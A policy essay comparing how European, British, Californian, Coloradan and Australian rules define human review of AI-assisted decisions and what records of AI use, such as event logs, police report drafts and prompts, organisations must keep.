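| UK | Nobody assessed the rejected applicants or considered their data | The rejections are generally lawful if the company provides the safeguards |
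| California, from 2027 | The manager did not analyze the output or other relevant information | The company owes applicants notice and access, and an opt-out unless an exception applies |

The SCHUFA ruling would strengthen the argument under European law. If the manager invites everyone on every list, the ranking determines who gets an interview, and a court could treat the ranking as the decision. The company might reply that automated sifting is necessary before it can enter into an employment contract. That is hard to believe when there are only 200 applications, which a manager could read in a few days.

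The 190 applicants who are not on the shortlist have the most to complain about. If the manager read all ten shortlisted applications closely and dropped two, her involvement in those ten decisions would be real, but nobody would have looked at the other 190 applications. For those applicants, the tool works exactly like the housing office's filter. Under the British draft, a careful review of one candidate does not count as human involvement in the decision about another.

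California's rules are a little more open to argument. The CPPA says a reviewer need not analyze "all" information, so a manager who studied the scores for all 200 applicants and opened a few dozen files might claim to have reviewed the whole ranking. Her claim would be stronger for the applicants whose files she opened.

### Proving that the review was real

An organization can escape the narrow test by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing. Commenters told the CPPA that businesses had avoided New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, in this way. The temptation to do this is probably greatest in the EU, where a company that admits a decision was automated may be admitting that it was unlawful. A British company has less reason to do it, because it can usually keep the automated process and add the required safeguards.

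Defenders of the test can answer that a nominal review does not satisfy it. The CPPA told critics that a business cannot avoid the rules by certifying that it is exempt, because the standard depends on what the reviewer does. The ICO took a similar view years before the current Act. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

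This explains the law well, but someone still has to find out which human reviews are real. Organizations' own descriptions are a poor guide. In the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO suggests that the figure is low partly because many call their systems "decision support." The assessment also cites a survey of organizations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Those answers cover all uses of AI, including trivial ones, and the ICO's interviews with employers give some reason to doubt that these checks are always meaningful.

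The company's file contains a list of ten names and ten invitations, and it would look the same if the manager had spent two days on the applications. The company would need a record to show that she had. The GDPR already requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. The ICO's draft advises more specifically that they "should keep a record of how the human was involved." The ICO uses "should" for good practice and "must" for legal requirements.

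An event log could supply part of the proof, such as which of the 200 files the manager opened and for how long. It could also show that over 40 vacancies she accepted all 400 of the tool's suggestions. That would look bad, although a good tool and an attentive manager might agree that often. A note of why she accepted or rejected each candidate, written at the time, would be stronger evidence. At a minute each, 200 notes would take her more than three hours, on top of reading the applications.

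The bright line therefore saves less work than its supporters suggest. A company that wants to stay outside the rules may need fuller records than one that admits the software decided. In Britain, admitting it could also be better for applicants. If eight of the 190 contest their rejection, the manager can read those eight files properly and write down what she found.

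## Recording when AI was more than a minor factor

A rule that covers only decisions AI makes alone misses most of AI's influence, because AI now usually advises. The rule leaves out every decision that a person gave some real thought, even when the software's advice changed the outcome.

A manager who sees a low AI score before she opens an application may look for reasons to reject the applicant as she reads. If she knows the job well, reads the whole file and has full authority over the result, her involvement counts as meaningful, but the applicant may still have been rejected because of the score. A broader test, based on whether AI was more than a minor factor, covers this case. It also gives companies less reason to add a reviewer who does almost nothing, because having a reviewer no longer exempts the decision from the rules.

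The difficulty is deciding how much AI influence is enough to record, and then measuring how much there was. Colorado's attempt to do both is the most instructive so far, partly because its regulators published two competing answers.

### Colorado's definition

Colorado passed its first AI statute in 2024. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The replacement applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

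The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains a stakes test, which covers "consequential decisions" about education, jobs, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that small businesses and nonprofits must also comply with the act, whereas California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or personal data.

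The act also has a test for how much the technology contributed to a decision, called material influence. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a minor one. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

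Lawyers could read the requirement of an effect on the outcome in two ways. On a strict reading, a score counts only if the decision would have been different without it. On a looser reading, scoring someone is one of the listed ways to affect an outcome, and it is enough that the score changes how the decision is made. The difference matters most when the person and the software agree. If a manager would have rejected the applicant anyway, the law does not apply on the strict reading but may apply on the looser one.

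The 2024 act mostly avoided this problem. It covered an AI output that assisted a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, which a company could judge in advance from the design of its process. Ogletree, an employment law firm, considers the new standard higher. It is also harder to apply, because the effect a score had on a particular application depends on the manager who read it.

### Tools that only summarize

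The act excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The clause ends awkwardly with "of administrative processing", which might limit it to administrative work. A separate, clearer provision excludes from the definition of a consequential decision any use of the technology to summarize, organize or present information for human review, unless the system also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

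A private landlord in Colorado could therefore use AI to condense a rental application to one page, and the act would probably not apply, even if the letting agent read nothing else. The summary that leaves out the doctor's letter is an example of this kind of output. The legislature had a practical reason for the exclusion, since offices use such software all day and few people would want a legal notice about a translation. But the exclusion depends only on the type of output, regardless of how much a summary leaves out.

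Proposed rules would narrow the gap a little. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) defines "other inference" as any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion. A summary stating that an applicant paid rent late four times last year would stay outside the act, but one that called her unreliable would contain an inference. Language models easily add judgments like this, so a company that wants to rely on the exclusion would need to check its summaries for them.

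### What a company has to keep

For at least three years after each decision, a company that uses covered technology must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the act. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. All of these describe the system, and the retention clause doesn't mention records of individual decisions.

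The act's other duties require more information than that clause suggests. After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the company has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and ask for a human to reconsider the decision if that is commercially reasonable.

The Colorado Department of Law's detailed rules, proposed in August as *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would also require the company to describe the human's role. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with his interviewers' scores. By contrast, a lender that refuses a loan under Regulation B need not separate the model's reasons from the officer's. Under the August draft, a company would also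 fail to comply if it couldn't explain how the technology influenced the decision.

The same draft makes a large exception for companies that already send a notice under federal credit or consumer-reporting law. Such a company could rely on that notice if it added details of the technology and of the person's rights, but it would not have to describe AI's role. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI and consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The other 77 could learn which product the employer used but not how much it affected the decision.

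The company would also have to hand over, on request, the final score, ranking or recommendation and all the inputs about the person. It can do that only if it has stored them, so the draft in effect requires an event log for covered decisions.

The fullest record is required at the last stage, human review. If a rejected applicant obtains a review, the company would have to record who the reviewer was, her training and authority, when she did the review, what evidence was available to her, whether she changed the result, and her written justification. This is close to a complete record of the reviewer's decision, but the manager who made the original decision need not have written anything comparable.

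Even that record lists the evidence available to the reviewer rather than the evidence she used. In a comment filed on October 24 and published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers actually considered. The change looks small but would make the entry far more useful to someone challenging the result.

### The two standards

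The act lets the attorney general, who heads the Department of Law, clarify what counts as material influence with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Before the Department wrote anything, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that "non-de minimis" was a much lower threshold than California's and asked for a tighter standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other advocacy groups supported the statute's definition as it stood. On August 11 the Department published two alternative standards and asked the public which to adopt.

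| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is minor if | Its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be minor if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | A prior judgment; proof that the decision-maker never saw the output, or decided against it; a documented cut-off applied to everyone; other persuasive evidence of independent judgment | An independent review of substantial other information that fits the outcome, by someone with the authority and subject knowledge to decide |

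Both contain the same presumption. The Department would presume material influence if three conditions were met. First, the technology produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference about the person, or it set a threshold or limited the options. Second, the decision-maker saw the output before or while deciding, or the company used it to screen what she saw. Third, the outcome was consistent with the output.

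Once these conditions hold, the company has to produce evidence that the output was only a minor factor. It is sensible to put the burden on the company because it has the file and the log and can ask the manager what she did, while the attorney general starts with at most a complaint.

The standards differ in what that evidence has to show. Under Standard 1, most of it concerns whether the output could have affected the decision at all. A log can show that the manager never opened the score, and a timestamp can show that she wrote down her conclusion first. Standard 2 concerns the quality of her work. Its references to authority, understanding and review of other information resemble California's test for human involvement, but it also requires the other information to have played a much larger role than the output.

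### One rejected application

Suppose a trucking company in Denver is hiring a dispatcher. An AI system scores one applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends rejecting him. The hiring manager sees the score, spends 15 minutes reading his résumé and cover letter, notices that he has no dispatching experience, and rejects him.

The presumption applies under both standards because the score was about him, the manager saw it before she decided, and the result matched it.

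Under Standard 1 the company would struggle to rebut it. The manager saw the score, followed it and had written nothing down beforehand, and the company had no documented rule that dispatchers need experience. The company can argue that the applicant's lack of experience mattered more than the score, but under this standard an output does not become minor just because something else weighed more. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that a recommendation that merely nudges a decision would probably be covered. The company would then have to tell the applicant what part the AI played, offer him the chance to correct his data, and keep its compliance records for three years.

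Under Standard 2 the company would probably succeed. The manager read substantial information besides the score, that information supported her conclusion, she knew the job, and the choice was hers. The applicant would have no right under the act to an explanation or a second look, and the act's retention duty would not apply to his rejection.

Small changes to what the manager did produce different results:

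| What the manager did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the score, then read the résumé | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Saw only the score | Covered | Covered |
| Read the résumé, wrote "reject", then saw the score | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Glanced at the résumé, wrote "reject", then saw the score | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| Never saw the application, because the software had removed it | Probably covered | Probably covered |

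In the fourth row, the AI had no part in the hasty manager's conclusion, yet Standard 2 makes the presumption harder to rebut because she reviewed so little. A company could still argue that the score had no effect on the outcome, as the statute requires. But the example shows that Standard 2 partly measures diligence rather than influence.

The first row is more worrying because it is probably very common. A manager who starts with 41 in mind may read a résumé less generously than she otherwise would. Whether or not she does, the file would contain everything the company needs for its defense under Standard 2, including the 15 minutes, the résumé and the missing experience.

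A judgment recorded before the manager sees the AI's score is better evidence, and it can also count against the company. Suppose she wrote "interview" after reading the résumé, then changed it to "reject" when she saw the score. The first entry might have helped the company rebut the presumption, but it would now be the applicant's best proof that the AI mattered. By rewarding companies for making such entries, Standard 1 would have encouraged them to create evidence that hardly any other regime produces.

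It would also have used up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the manager has to read each application before she sees the AI output. With 200 applicants at 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading. Most companies that bought the software to avoid this reading would have accepted coverage and sent the notices, which is tolerable for applicants but not what the industry wanted.

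### The October draft and its critics

The Colorado Attorney General's office planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The interim draft is dated October 6, 20 days before the public hearing. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, explains that the interim draft took up Standard 2.

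The interim draft kept the presumption. A company could rebut it with an independent review of substantial information, a consistently applied hard cut-off (taken from Standard 1), or other evidence from the time of the decision. A prior judgment would seem to qualify as such evidence, but a company that can rely on a reviewer's reading of the file has little reason to record that judgment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained in September, in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, that the proposed rules risked covering ordinary business activity. It welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but still objects to the presumption, particularly the condition that the outcome be consistent with the output. Crenshaw argues that this condition confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool for her own reasons, and the more accurate the tool is, the more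 often that will happen. The presumption would apply each time, although the statute requires the output to affect the outcome.

This is correct as a point about evidence, but the presumption doesn't depend on agreement alone. Requiring agreement also narrows the presumption, which would otherwise cover managers who saw the recommendation and overruled it.

The Chamber wants to drop the condition and base the standard on the reviewer's authority, knowledge, independent review and ability to reject the result. The attorney general might then have to prove that the AI mattered, using files that the company wrote. A presumption determines who has to produce evidence when the truth is hard to establish, and a reviewer who had her own grounds can rebut this one by showing what they were.

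Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to conduct human review, which the act treats as a protection. This would have been a strong objection to Standard 1, under which a careful review after seeing the score might not have helped the company. It is much weaker against the interim draft, because a careful review is one way to rebut the presumption.

EPIC, by contrast, filed comments jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions companies could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified on October 26 that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm, as EPIC reported two days later.

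Standard 2 gives some grounds for that worry. To stay outside the act, a company needs to show that other information played a significantly larger role, and the main witness is the manager whose decision is in question. Few managers will say that they followed the score. A résumé and one sentence about experience may satisfy an investigator, and a company can easily supply both for almost any rejection.

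Business groups answer that real human judgment protects applicants and that the law should reward it. In its submission *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asks for a standard based on human involvement. It also wants the rules to recognize that software does not materially influence a decision when it sorts cases for human review. That is reasonable for cases that a person then examines properly, but not for those that the software doesn't select and nobody sees.

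The way Colorado enforces the act makes wrongly treating an AI score as minor much harder to detect than the opposite mistake. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. When a company wrongly treats its score as minor, the applicant receives no description of AI's role and so has little reason to complain. The opposite mistake leads the company to send an unnecessary letter and perhaps reconsider a few cases. This imbalance is a good reason to keep the presumption, even though it will sometimes cover decisions that the AI did not change.

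### Weeks before the act takes effect

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, but rules on material influence are optional. No final rules appear to have been published by early December, so a company preparing for January has only the statute's definition and an interim draft that could still change.

Technology, banking and other business groups asked at the hearing for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants the duties to begin at least 12 months after the final rules. Crenshaw reports that the Department has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but objects that such a statement would not bind the Department later.

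An April 2026 lawsuit by the AI developer xAI over the 2024 act adds to the uncertainty. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended. The legislature has since replaced that act, and it is unclear how far the suspension applies to the new one. A company would be taking a risk if it assumed that nobody will enforce the new act in January.

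### Australia's "substantially and directly related"

Three other rules also cover AI that advises, but they avoid some of Colorado's difficulties by measuring something easier to observe.

Australia's requirement begins on December 10, 2026, under amendments to the federal Privacy Act. An organization must explain in its privacy policy how it uses any computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. This applies only if the program uses personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

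This wording concerns how the program's task relates to the decision. Scoring a job applicant is closely connected to choosing whom to hire, regardless of what the manager thinks of the score, so the trucking company's tool would probably count if the company operated in Australia. The company could decide this once for the whole process, without asking how long the manager spent on each résumé. A one-page summary of an application, which Colorado's act would probably exclude, might count too, since preparing the text on which someone bases a decision arguably has a substantial and direct connection to that decision.

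The resulting duty is light. The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to in this way. That amounts to a public, fairly general entry in a system inventory. A rejected applicant could learn that the company uses software in hiring but not that it gave him 41, and the duty does not require the company to keep a record of his case.

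### The EU's documented exemption

The EU's AI Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including recruitment and eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making." The phrase is close to Colorado's, but the EU applies it to the system as a whole, and the provider that develops it makes the assessment.

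The system must also fit one of four descriptions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, which could include sorting incoming documents by type. It may improve the result of work that a human has already completed, which could include polishing the wording of a finished refusal letter. It may detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Or it may perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

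No system qualifies if it profiles people, which broadly means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or economic situation. The trucking company's score would almost certainly be profiling, so it would be high-risk however carefully the manager read the résumé and whatever she said about how she weighed the score. The same would be true of the later score at the housing office. Under Colorado's Standard 1, by contrast, a prior judgment could take the housing office's score outside the rules.

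Summaries are again the difficult case. A provider could call summarizing a file a preparatory task, and the exemption may apply if the tool does not evaluate people. A caseworker who reads only the summary would then rely on a system its provider had classified as having no material influence.

Article 6(4) does require the provider to document its assessment that the system is not high-risk before putting it on the market or into service, and to give that documentation to a national authority on request. Colorado has no equivalent duty to record why a tool falls outside its act. If the housing office's summaries turn out to omit medical evidence, a European regulator could request the assessment and check whether the provider had considered that possibility. The assessment would still not show what any caseworker read, and the duty to keep event logs applies only to systems that remain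 high-risk.

### California's employment records

California has the most straightforward rule, which comes from anti-discrimination law. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations on automated employment decisions that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. They exclude word processors, spreadsheets and similar software, as long as the software doesn't make such decisions itself.

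The word "facilitates" sets no minimum for how much a tool must influence a decision. It covers a résumé screener, a scored video interview or a ranking of candidates, whether the manager relied heavily on the output or barely considered it. An employer in California can take its scoring tool outside the state's privacy rules by having a manager properly review each case, but the tool remains subject to the employment regulations.

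Employers must keep the data from these systems, along with applications, selection criteria and other personnel records, for four years, up from two. The data include the system's inputs about an applicant and its outputs, so the trucking company would have to keep the résumé details and the score of 41 even if the manager had never opened the score.

The regulations preserve the records needed to compare applicants, but they don't require the manager to write down what she thought of an applicant's score, and he receives no notice of it. If he later claims discrimination, his lawyer can ask for the scores of all 200 applicants and check who received low ones and whether the manager interviewed any of those people.

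## Logging every use and deciding later what to keep

California's employment regulations require employers to keep an applicant's score whether or not the manager looked at it. An organization can do the same for every use of AI by having the software log what it does and deciding later which records to keep.

The main argument for logging every use is that nobody can tell at the time which cases will matter. An application that a caseworker refuses after reading an AI summary looks like the others she handled that week. Three months later the applicant's lawyer produces a doctor's letter, and the office needs to know whether the summary mentioned it. If nobody saved the summary, running the tool again may not help, because a language model can write a different summary each time and the supplier may have changed the model.

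Storage costs little by comparison. If the text of an application and everything AI wrote about it came to one megabyte, an office with 10,000 cases a year would need 10 gigabytes, far less than a phone holds. Scans and video need more room, but offices usually keep those already.

Automatic logging also avoids Colorado's argument over how much a score mattered, since the software saves the score either way.

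### Police reports in California

California's law on police reports is the clearest example of a rule that applies however little AI contributed. It followed a dispute over report-writing software, chiefly Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon sells. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how such software works. An officer uploads body camera footage and selects the type of incident. The AI writes a first draft from the audio alone, so officers are advised to describe aloud what they see. The officer then fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it.

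StateScoop reported that the draft disappears when the officer closes the window, and that nothing shows which words came from the AI. The digital rights group EFF found that Axon had chosen this design. When asked whether anyone could later see what the AI had written, an Axon product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

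If the footage survives, a defense lawyer can find a mistake in the report by listening to the recording, but she can't tell from it whether the officer or the AI made the mistake. EFF gives the example of an officer who contradicts his report in testimony and then blames the AI for that passage. Without the AI's draft, it is hard to prove him wrong, and an honest officer would find it just as hard to prove that the AI did write the passage.

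Such mistakes can be hard to predict. In testimony cited in the committee's analysis, a health care worker said that software had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

SB 524 became law on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. If an officer uses AI to write any part of an official report, the report must name each program and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI used.

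A report therefore carries the same statement whether AI wrote one paragraph or all of it. The Peace Officers Research Association of California objected that this would stigmatize officers who had used AI only to correct their grammar, and that an officer might break the rule by using a spell-checker. The law's definition addresses most of this objection. It covers systems that draft a narrative from body camera or in-car footage, or that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. Because coverage depends on the kind of tool and not the amount of help, an officer who types her notes into a general chatbot may fall outside the law even if the chatbot writes the whole report.

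EFF supported the law partly because judges and defense lawyers can compare the first draft with the final report. The comparison shows every change the officer made, but not whether she checked the passages she left unchanged. The law also requires agencies to keep only the first draft. If an officer rejects that draft and generates another, the agency could comply by keeping only the rejected one, even though the final report isn't based on it.

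The bill's sponsors told the committee that police would only need to change Draft One's settings to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the product manager's account of how the software handled drafts.

Police are still interested in these tools despite the law. The San Diego police, who had earlier barred officers from writing reports with AI, asked in July for information about software that could help write them. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (Mcwhinney, 2026) puts the estimated contract value at $500,000 to $3 million. Prosecutors elsewhere are also raising the issue of disclosure. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) describes an email to Arizona police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives.

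### The EU's logging duties

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep event logs, but for most systems it doesn't list the events. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the organization that uses it. The Act doesn't require logging everything, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant. These duties don't apply if the provider has documented that its system is exempt because it doesn't materially influence decisions.

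Logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. When police run such a search on recorded material, they must also document each use in the case file, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This duty applies even if the match added nothing to the investigation.

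Under the EU AI Act, both the provider of a high-risk system and the organization using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets the user's. A housing office that rents a cloud service may control very little of the log, so it would need a contract that gives it access.

Six months is short compared with the four years that California employers must keep applicants' data. Both articles also call for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. For housing decisions, the period should be at least as long as an applicant has to appeal.

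The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment or eligibility for essential public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
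| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Already on the market or in use, and intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without a change |

If a public housing office started using a high-risk scoring tool in November 2027, it might not have to keep logs under the Act until August 2030. A private company with an older system might never have to keep them if the system never changes significantly.

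### Where the human is missing

A word-for-word log of every recommendation still can't show why a caseworker accepted one. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that such logs are insufficient for Article 12 when people and AI work together. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody exercised.

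The paper proposes a minimum set of extra log entries. These include when authority passed between the person and the system, when someone reviewed the work, any corrections, and who owned the final decision. The log would also compare the system's declared role with its observed one. In the housing office, that comparison could show that caseworkers had approved every recommendation from a tool the office calls advisory.

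This is an ambitious reading of the law, because Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify people only when the system is biometric. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, so it can't show how well the extra entries would work in a busy office. The practical criticism is sound, though, and the police software supports it. Axon has promoted its audit log as the main safeguard, but the examples EFF obtained contained little information about how officers used the tool.

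Article 26 separately requires organizations to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organizational chart won't prove they have done so. It recommends evidence including a named reviewer, what she has authority to decide, what should prompt her to intervene, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A log that only saves the software's outputs won't contain this evidence.

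### Two unfinished standards

Two technical standards should help providers decide which events to log. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging and a model for organizing the information. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard is meant to provide the link to the AI Act, so that providers who follow it can presume they have complied with the Act.

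By June 2026 the international standard was in final draft and the European one was out for comment. Neither appears to have been finished by early December. iTeh Standards' catalog page *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. That would leave providers less than six months before the first duties apply.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market. It includes requirements for choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and protecting the logs and people's privacy. The German engineering association VDE notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance, from changes around it, such as new users. The draft's only section on the people who review results concerns biometric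 identification. The finished standard probably won't settle what a housing office's caseworkers need to write down.

### Prompts, drafts and outputs as official records

Public bodies already had rules for deciding which papers to keep, and national archives have extended those rules to AI prompts and outputs. The archives disagree about where to start.

A US agency asks whether the material is a federal record. The signs NARA lists include relying on it in a decision, circulating it to others and putting it into an agency system. Text that stays on a commercial chatbot's servers may not legally count as having reached the agency. But if staff use AI to search for documents in response to a freedom of information request, the agency may decide to keep the prompts in case it has to defend the search in court.

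Federal agencies don't have to keep every record for long. An agency may destroy a "transitory" record once staff no longer need it, if that happens within 180 days and no legal or financial duty requires the record. It may destroy an "intermediary" record, which staff use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An AI draft of an official report could fit that second description. The federal rule could then allow an agency to delete the draft once the report exists, which is when California's police would have to start keeping such a draft.

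The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that agencies create or receive as official records. How long an agency should keep each record depends on the value of the final document, the risk, and the "overall contribution" of the AI output. Agencies must keep outputs that contribute significantly to a high-value document or provide evidence for a decision. They can usually discard minor drafts and material for reference only. For example, an agency may delete a draft transcript of a routine meeting once it has accepted the minutes.

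Agencies can discard most prompts too, but when an agency keeps an important output, it may also need the prompt and sources to show how the AI produced it. If an agency can't save evidence that its own risk assessment calls for, the archive suggests reconsidering whether to use AI for that task. The archive also recommends labeling unreviewed AI content as unconfirmed. That label would be useful on the housing office's summaries because event logs rarely show that nobody checked something.

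Other public bodies treat prompts as records. King County, in Washington State, counts prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business, and their retention periods depend on their content and function. State Records of South Australia lists prompts and outputs as one of two main types of official AI record, alongside documents about the system itself.

The two starting points can lead to the same deletion, but they differ when nobody thinks about whether to keep an exchange. A US employee who decides her chatbot exchange is not a record can delete it without an approved schedule, while an Australian employee can delete hers only under a rule that permits it. The Australian approach is safer for decisions about people, because relying on an output doesn't always feel important at the time.

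### Agents and thousands of small steps

An AI agent asked to prepare a housing application might search for the applicant's records, open 40 documents, query a benefits database, set aside most of what it found and draft a recommendation. If it took 2,000 steps per case (an illustrative figure), logging every step of 10,000 cases a year would produce 20 million entries.

Hardly any of those steps would pass a test of significance. But suppose that at step 212 the agent searched under a misspelled surname and so never found the doctor's letter. The caseworker would see only a fluent recommendation. The step's importance would become clear only after someone noticed the mistake, and by then only a complete log could show the cause. The argument for logging everything is therefore stronger for agents than for a tool that writes one summary, even though nobody could read the whole log.

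An office therefore needs a short record as well as the full one. The entries in the interaction-trace paper suit agents well because they focus on the moments when responsibility shifts. For a housing application, the short record might have ten entries instead of 2,000. These could cover what the caseworker asked the agent to do, which actions it could take alone, where it stopped for approval, what she saw at that point, and what she decided.

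Comparing the agent's declared role with what it actually did is especially useful here. The office may describe its agent as preparing files for caseworkers, while the log shows that it also closed applications it classified as duplicates, which means it filtered out those applicants. Adding more approval points might not help, since a caseworker who has to approve 30 steps in each case will probably stop reading them.

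### Objections to keeping everything

Logging copies the most sensitive parts of a file, such as a medical history, into a second place. European data protection law requires organizations to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The blog datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but data protection law takes precedence where it provides otherwise. These rules support keeping logs for a limited time. An office can reduce copying by saving a reference to each document the tool processed, provided that its filing system preserves the version processed.

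Staff also have reasons to worry about logging every use. A log that shows whether a caseworker opened the original file also shows how quickly she worked. In one of NARA's scenarios, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform, and its security department then extracts one person's history for an investigation. The California police association feared that honest mistakes in documenting AI use could lead to accusations of falsifying reports. Staff who expect that kind of scrutiny may turn to a chatbot on their own phones, leaving the office with no log of that use. The best response is to restrict access, for example by letting an auditor see the entries for a case under review while line managers see only totals. This works only if senior staff can't easily waive the restriction.

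Lawyers worry about what opponents might find in the logs. Hart (2025), in *The Legal Ramifications of GenAI on Records Management*, warns that prompts and outputs can become legal records and create risks in audits and litigation. In King County they are also open to public disclosure requests. This is a weak reason not to log decisions about people, because the risk is that the person affected might learn something relevant to her case. It is a stronger reason not to log idle questions, which can look damaging out of context. A short, fixed retention period deals with most of those, as long as the organization stops deleting records when a dispute begins.

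Cost aside, a log that nobody reads may give false comfort, but the office doesn't have to read all of it. It can check a random sample for common faults and search the rest when it learns of a particular problem.

### A policy for 10,000 cases

Several published policies already call for keeping more records as the stakes and AI's contribution rise. The most detailed is from the National Archives of Australia, and the Florida League of Cities gives similar advice. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Australia's Department of Finance refers staff to the archive's guidance and requires them to consult its privacy team before using personal information with Microsoft's Copilot. According to RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, the department also limits public AI tools to unclassified information. These controls depend on the tool and the data, so they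 limit what may go into a log before anyone considers what to keep.

The housing office could combine these ideas in the policy below. All its figures are illustrative, including the retention periods.

| Tier | When it applies | Cases a year | Fields the office keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI did only clerical work, such as correcting spelling | 2,000 | Case number, user, tool and version, time, prompt, output, documents the tool read | Six months |
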